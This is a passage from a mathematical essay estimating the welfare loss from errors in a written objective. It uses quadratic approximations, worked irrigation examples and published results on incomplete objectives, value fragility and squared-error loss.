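where σ_ij is the covariance of the two factors, a_i is how far the best action moves per unit of factor i, and u_aa is the second derivative of utility with respect to the action. Since −u_aa is the curvature h, each entry equals hσ_ija_ia_j. If the person ignores every factor, the first term equals ½ tr(JᵀHJΣ_θ), the expected loss from errors in an objective's other parameters, because ignoring a factor means making an error equal to its whole deviation from the default.

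Gabaix uses this quadratic form partly to avoid a regress that Simon pointed out, in which deciding what to think about can be harder than the original decision. The person in the model only needs to know the derivatives at the default.

#### Which factors drop out

When the factors are uncorrelated, the person can consider each one separately. The first bit of attention to factor i saves Λ_ii per unit and costs κ per unit. If Λ_ii is no greater than κ, the factor drops out completely. Otherwise the best level of attention is

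k_i = 1 − κ/Λ_ii

Since Λ_ii = ha_i²σ_i², a factor drops out when its typical effect on the best action, |a_i|σ_i, is at most √(κ/h). A factor that varies a lot can therefore still drop out if the best action depends on it only weakly.

For someone writing an objective, the factor is the gap between a dimension's default and its best value. Then a_i = 1 and Λ_ii = h_i m_i², so dimensions with h_i m_i² ≤ κ drop out.

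This result depends on the cost of attention being proportional to k_i. Gabaix also considers a fixed cost κ for any attention at all and a quadratic cost κk_i²:

| Λ_ii/κ | Attention with fixed cost | With linear cost | With quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Of the power costs Gabaix considers, only the linear one both makes unimportant factors drop out and lets attention rise smoothly. A fixed cost makes attention jump from none to full, while a quadratic cost never makes any factor drop out.

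The quadratic case has the same form as partial adjustment, where error in the estimate causes a loss of ½h_iσ_i²k². This loss acts as a quadratic cost with κ = ½h_iσ_i². Noise in the estimate is therefore a reason to adjust a dimension less, but never a reason to ignore it. Only some other cost, such as the time it takes to consider the dimension, can justify ignoring it.

In *Online Appendix for "A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality"*, Gabaix (2014) suggests as a rough baseline that people look for information that accounts for at least 10 per cent of the variance of their decision. At most ten uncorrelated factors can meet that standard. The estimates of attention he cites vary widely. One study found that shoppers give taxes a weight of 0.35, where 1 is full attention, and another found that car buyers give fuel prices a weight of 0.72, although a third study, also of car buyers,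 could not rule out full attention.

#### Correlated factors and the choice of list

A person who ignores covariances may drop factors that matter a great deal together. This happens with the hundred factors that all pushed the choice the same way when κ = 0.02. Each Λ_ii is 0.01, so someone who considers only variances ignores all of them and loses 50. Someone who also considers covariances would spread a total attention of 98 over the factors, which carries an attention penalty of 1.96 and reduces the loss to 0.02.

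How a person lists the factors also affects which ones they ignore. In one of Gabaix's examples, someone has to predict real wage growth. A person who sees nominal wage growth and inflation as separate factors may pay too little attention to inflation and overestimate real growth when inflation is high. A person who sees real wage growth directly does not make this mistake. The manufacturer with many ovens had a similar choice between listing each oven's output and listing the total.

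### What keeps a default in place

All these comparisons assume that an unspecified dimension stays at its default. That is reasonable if bakers leave an ingredient alone unless the recipe mentions it, but not if an optimiser can trade the ingredient for something the objective rewards.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021) analyse a case where people always want more of every attribute, limited resources force trade-offs, and the written objective rewards only some of the attributes. They prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. The distance m_i then depends on how far the optimiser can push the attribute, and past values predict it poorly.

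Suppose last year's amount of butter was off by 1 and a new estimate is typically off by 2. If bakers keep last year's amount when the recipe doesn't specify one, it is better to leave butter unspecified, because the mean squared displacement is 1 rather than 4. But a purchasing system that minimises cost subject to the listed settings will cut the butter to zero. If zero is 10 away from the best amount, the squared displacement is 100, so even the poor estimate is well worth including. The manufacturer could do better still by making last year's amount a fixed requirement, which needs no tests and keeps the squared displacement at 1.

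## Checking the estimate and recognising where it fails

Anyone with a model of the welfare function can test the trace formula by simulation. The analyst draws a random specification error, puts it into the written objective, finds the best outcome under that objective, and subtracts that outcome's true welfare from W(x\*). The average over many draws is the expected loss without the approximation, which the analyst can compare with ½ tr(HΣ). Because the simulation uses the same welfare function that supplied H, it tests only the approximation and can't show whether that function leaves out something people care about.

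### An example with an exact answer

Suppose a farmer waters several fields. A field that gets x units of water yields welfare of log x − x, where log x is the value of the crop and x is the cost of the water. The best amount is 1, and the curvature there is also 1. An error of e in the amount loses e − log(1 + e). If the error is equally likely to be s or −s, the expected loss is

½[s − log(1 + s)] + ½[−s − log(1 − s)] = −½ log(1 − s²)

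while the trace formula gives ½s².

The farmer could instead write down the price of water and let an irrigation system choose the amount. If the true price is 1 and the farmer writes 1 + g, the system applies 1/(1 + g) units. This is a weight error, and since the curvature is 1, the formula again gives ½s² when g is s or −s.

| Size of error, s | Formula | Exact loss, error in amount | Exact loss, error in price |
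|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00503 | 0.00508 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.189 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.830 | 3.43 |

At s = 0.1 the formula is within 2 per cent of both exact losses. At s = 0.9 it gives about half the loss from errors in the amount and less than an eighth of the loss from errors in the price. Price errors do more harm because the displacement they cause is not proportional to the error, although the formula assumes it is. When the farmer writes a price of 0.1, the system applies ten times the best amount of water. A simulation that adds random errors directly to the outcome would not capture this, so the errors have to be added to the objective.

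Adding more fields doesn't change the percentage gap because total welfare is the sum of the welfare from each field. The value of the single loaf of bread was not a sum of this kind, and many small errors together made the formula fail.

#### Halving the errors

A quick test is to run the simulation again with every error half as large. If the loss is quadratic, it should fall to a quarter of its previous value. Reducing the error in the amount of water from 0.1 to 0.05 divides the loss by 4.02, but reducing it from 0.9 to 0.45 divides it by 7.3, so the larger errors are well outside the range where the formula works.

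A ratio close to 2 suggests that the optimum is at a boundary. Suppose the pump can deliver at most 0.8 units. Welfare is still rising there, with a slope of 0.25, so any shortfall causes a first-order loss. Delivering 0.7 units loses 0.0335, nearly seven times the 0.005 that the formula gives for an error of 0.1. Halving the shortfall divides the loss by only 2.3.

#### Choosing the draws

The simulated errors should not produce impossible outcomes. If the errors in the amount of water are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2.3 per cent of draws give zero or negative water, where log x − x has no finite value. The analyst then has to decide what would happen to a field with no water.

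The analyst can measure the formula's error with far fewer draws by using each draw with both signs and subtracting ½eᵀHe from each loss before averaging. The subtraction removes the quadratic part of the loss, and the two signs cancel the cubic part. With normal errors and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula understates the loss by about 0.000075. Measuring this gap to within a third of its size takes about 80,000 independent draws, because the losses vary so much, but only about 100 pairs with this method.

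### An exact formula for decisions that jump

The trace formula does not apply when a small error can make the best decision jump, as it can with a linear objective. Aldridge derives an exact expression that covers this case. A planner minimises a cost that is linear in uncertain prices c, plus any known term, and acts on the mean prices μ. Let π\*(c) be the best decision if the prices were c.

Imagine the prices moving in a straight line from μ to their actual values, passing through c_s = μ + s(c − μ) as s goes from 0 to 1. A planner who could keep adjusting would choose π\*(c_s) at each point, while one who acts on the mean stays at π\*(μ). The extra cost of staying put grows at a rate equal to the change in prices times the difference between these two decisions. Adding it up along the line and averaging over c gives

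expected loss = −∫₀¹ E[(c − μ)ᵀπ\*(c_s)] ds

The term with π\*(μ) drops out because c − μ has mean zero. The integrand, including its minus sign, equals −Cov(c_s, π\*(c_s))/s.

This quantity never falls as s increases, because the further prices move in one direction, the further the best plan shifts away from whatever is becoming more expensive. Its average along the line therefore lies between zero and its final value:

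0 ≤ expected loss ≤ −Cov(c, π\*(c))

The loss is exactly half this upper bound if decisions respond linearly to prices. The identity holds even if decisions are nonlinear or discontinuous.

#### Whether to plant a field

Aldridge's one-dimensional example can describe a farmer who decides what share of a field, from 0 to 1, to plant with a new crop. Planting the whole field has a net cost c, uniformly distributed between −2 and 1, where a negative cost is a profit. The mean is −½, so a farmer who acts on the mean plants the whole field and has an expected cost of −½. A farmer who knew c would plant only when it was negative. This happens two thirds of the time, and c then averages −1, so the expected cost is −2/3. The loss from not knowing c is therefore 1/6.

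In the integral, the best decision changes only when c_s crosses zero. The mean cost is −½ and the highest possible cost is 1.5 above it, so c_s cannot reach zero until s = 1/3. The integrand is therefore zero up to that point and 3/8 − 1/(24s²) after it. The integral is 1/4 − 1/12 = 1/6, as it should be. The integrand's final value, at s = 1, is the covariance bound, 1/3.

The loss is again half the bound, but only by coincidence, since the decision here is all or nothing. If the cost ranged from −2.5 to 0.5, the loss would be a fifth of the bound. If it ranged from −1.5 to 1.5, the mean would be at the point where the decision flips, and the loss would equal the bound. So a ratio near one half doesn't prove that decisions respond linearly.

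Aldridge defines the decision-stability margin, s\*, as the value of s at which decisions start to respond. This margin multiplies the upper bound by 1 − s\*, so a margin of 1/3 lowers the bound for the field from 1/3 to 2/9.

The identity held to within numerical error in tests on seven classes of problem and eight cost distributions, with a million draws for each combination. But it generally saves no computation, because finding the covariance requires solving the problem again for every draw, just as a direct simulation does. Its main use is to show which movements in prices and decisions cause the loss.

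### Objectives that omit something

Some results about misspecified objectives imply much worse outcomes than the trace formula does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an optimiser with limited resources drives unrewarded attributes to their minimum, and they also examined when this makes the outcome arbitrarily bad.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is that for every welfare level u, the set of outcomes that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, anyone who keeps moving in one direction eventually breaks the resource limit or falls below u. If this condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective pushes welfare below any chosen level, provided that an unrewarded attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that if the condition fails, this guarantee fails for some incomplete objective.

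The earlier example of happiness x and beauty y, with a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, satisfies the condition. Welfare is x + y, and its best value is about 6.64. An objective that counts only happiness drives beauty to its minimum:

| Lowest possible beauty | Happiness reached | Welfare | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.4 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.7 | 12.3 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.7 | 102.3 |

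Happiness cannot exceed 4.32 however much beauty the optimiser gives up, so the loss grows without limit as the minimum falls. The weight-error formula gives 0.36 for this omission in every row because it uses only the slopes and curvature at the best outcome.

#### Neth's objections to the compactness condition

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it ignores how low the attributes can actually go. In the first row of the table, someone who starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty ends up slightly better off, even though the condition holds.

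The condition is too strong because it excludes any welfare function with a lower limit. If welfare can never fall below zero, the outcomes worth at least zero include every feasible outcome, and that set is unbounded once the attributes' minimum levels are ignored. Neth's example replaces x + y with 1/(1 + exp(−(x + y))), which lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every outcome as before, and maximising happiness alone still leads to the same poor corner, but the condition no longer holds.

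Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. Some unrewarded attribute must currently be above its minimum, and every feasible outcome with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than the present situation. If so, optimisation that settles on a final state leaves things worse than they are now. Someone with 3 units of each attribute satisfies this condition, because their welfare of 6 is more than the 4.25 available without beauty, but someone with 2 of each does not. Actual Balance depends only on how welfare ranks outcomes, so it can hold whether or not welfare has a lower limit.

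#### Stopping before the end

Both results describe where optimisation ends, but welfare may rise at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. For every pair of attributes, when the objective rewarded only those two, welfare rose at first, levelled off and eventually fell below its starting point.

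They suggest updating the objective during optimisation so that it always rewards the attributes with the most marginal value per unit of resources. If the optimiser doesn't waste resources, this guarantees an improvement within some distance of the current state. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and its marginal value, and that people usually use a simplified objective because they cannot do so. Neth instead suggests stopping when welfare starts to fall, which requires people to know only whether it is rising or falling. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome, but it can reveal an omission that a simulation based on the same incomplete model would not.

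### Objectives that are right almost everywhere

An objective can also cause a disaster without omitting anything. In one model from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), an outcome is a point in a unit cube of any dimension, and welfare is a continuous function with values from 0 to 1. Developers accept a written objective if it differs from welfare by more than a tolerance α in less than a fraction β of sampled outcomes.

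For any positive α and β, however small, some acceptable objective leads to the worst possible outcome under unlimited optimisation. The proof adds a thin spike to the true welfare function at its lowest point. The resulting objective is still acceptable because the spike is so narrow, but its highest point is now where true welfare is lowest, so a strong optimiser chooses that outcome.

In a smaller example, two trains approach a junction where a system can set each of two switches to "straight" or "turn". People value the four combinations at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An objective that values the first three correctly but gives the crash a value of 1 is wrong about only one combination, but optimising it causes the crash.

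In these examples the errors are rare but very large. The trace formula assumes errors small enough that the written objective peaks near x\*. The spike moves the peak to the worst outcome, so the displacement is large even though the two functions agree almost everywhere.

Cross and colleagues emphasise that they have shown only that such objectives exist. They call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating how likely a catastrophe is would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might produce, which their model doesn't include.

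#### Getting every trade-off wrong

In another model, Cross and colleagues consider written objectives that include every attribute people care about and always increase with each one, but may make any trade-off between them. Such an objective leads to an efficient outcome, where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that some objective of this kind can reduce welfare to a given level or below if and only if at least one efficient outcome has welfare that low. For example, a restaurant system whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

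This also limits the loss from wrong weights. If the attributes are happiness and beauty and neither can fall below zero, the worst efficient outcomes are the two corners, each worth 4.25, so wrong weights cannot lose more than 2.4. When the true weights are equal, a simple weighted sum reaches a corner only if it gives one attribute at least 19 times the weight of the other. Using equal weights when the true ones were 1.1 and 0.9 lost only 0.014. Cross and colleagues allow weights to be wrong by any amount, while the trace formula covers only small errors.

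#### When the error is small everywhere

A short argument from online alignment forums gives a much more reassuring result. Suppose the written objective u is within ε of welfare W for every possible outcome, and the optimiser chooses the outcome x′ that maximises u. Then

W(x′) ≥ u(x′) − ε ≥ u(x\*) − ε ≥ W(x\*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because x′ has the highest written score. The loss is therefore at most 2ε, however strong the optimiser is. Neither function has to be smooth, and x′ can be far from x\*.

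The catastrophic examples are consistent with this because their errors are large for some outcomes. At the top of the spike, the written objective is wrong by the full range of welfare. When an objective omits beauty, the error grows without limit as beauty falls. In both cases the objective may be accurate for the outcomes people have checked, but the optimiser finds an outcome they have not checked.

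The bound can be very pessimistic for ordinary small errors. Suppose welfare is −½x², outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and the written target is 0.1 instead of 0. Apart from a constant that does not affect the choice, the written objective differs from welfare by 0.1x. So ε is 0.1 and the bound is 0.2, but the actual loss is 0.005.

A sharper version uses the error only at the two outcomes that matter. If δ(x) is the written objective minus welfare, then

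loss ≤ δ(x′) − δ(x\*)

In the same example this gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, exactly twice the loss. When the error is linear in the outcome, this is the single-case version of Aldridge's covariance bound.

The most useful place to test an objective is therefore the outcome the optimiser chooses. Random outcomes are a poor substitute, especially in many dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a faulty region covering half the range of each dimension occupies less than a millionth of the volume, so a thousand random tests would almost certainly miss it.

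### Value as a product of factors

Another objection is that welfare may be a product of several factors, so that a very low value for one makes the total low even if the others are high. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay on how hard it would be to reach a nearly ideal future, suggests that the value of the future may be roughly a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With fifty factors, each at 95 per cent of its best level, the future would have only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of its possible value.

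If each factor in a product has a smooth peak, multiplying the factors does not make the formula underestimate the loss. Each factor's slope is zero at its peak, so the cross terms in H, which are products of those slopes, are also zero. H is therefore the same as it would be for a sum of the same factors. As long as every factor is between 0 and 1, the loss in the product is never greater than the sum of the separate losses. For fifty losses of 5 per cent, the formula gives 250 per cent, while the actual loss is 92 per cent.

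Fifty separate goods, each at 95 per cent, would still provide 95 per cent of their combined value. When the value is a product of fifty factors, each loss reduces the same total, as it did for the single loaf.

Since each factor's loss is quadratic near its peak, greater accuracy still helps a great deal:

| Size of errors | Each factor's level | Loss by the formula | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
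| Original | 95% | 250% | 92% |
| Halved | 98.75% | 62.5% | 47% |
| Quartered | 99.69% | 15.6% | 14.5% |

For larger losses, the formula works better when applied to the logarithm of value, which turns the product into a sum. In the first row, it then gives a fall of 2.5 in log value, which leaves exp(−2.5), or 8.2 per cent, of the value, close to the actual 7.7 per cent.

The reply works only if every factor is near its peak, and Forethought is mainly concerned with futures in which one is not. Forethought's *better futures* series, which contains the essay, lists six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Without the 0.03, the product would be 0.71. Most of the essay's examples are also large errors in one factor, such as a society that misunderstands what makes lives go well or treats digital minds as property.

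The essay also considers futures in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcome. Its toy model draws each factor at random between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03, and even a future at the 75th percentile has a value of only 0.034. The trace formula instead assumes that someone aims at the best level of every factor and narrowly misses. Which model is more accurate depends on whether the people writing the objective have recognised every factor and know roughly where its peak is.

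### Whether squared error suits real preferences

Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, examine how to judge a forecast by its effect on a decision. They conclude that the usual squared-error loss implies "highly restrictive and not particularly realistic" preferences, and that a local quadratic approximation does not justify using this loss. They propose a class of "location-dependent" loss functions instead.

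In the farmer's fields, the loss from an error depends on where the optimum lies. Suppose a crop given x units of water yields a·log x − x. The best amount of water is then a, and the curvature there is 1/a. For a crop that needs 1 unit, the formula gives a loss of about 0.125 from an error of 0.5. For a crop that needs 4 units, it gives a loss of about 0.031 from the same error. A single squared-error score would count the two errors equally.

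The trace formula avoids this problem because it evaluates H at the best outcome for the case in question. An analyst covering several cases should calculate the loss for each one and then average. If half the fields need 1 unit and half need 4, and errors are typically 10 per cent of the amount needed, the losses are 0.005 and 0.02, with an average of 0.0125. Using the average curvature and average variance in the formula instead gives 0.027, more than twice as much, because errors are larger where the curvature is lower.

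Granger and Machina's objection is stronger when errors are large. Suppose one adviser always recommends 0.45 units too little water for a field that needs 1 unit, and another always recommends 0.5 units too much. Squared error favours the first adviser, but the first adviser's actual loss is larger (0.148 against 0.095) because too little water does more harm than an equal excess. If both errors are a tenth as large, the losses are 0.00104 and 0.00121, and squared error ranks the advisers correctly.
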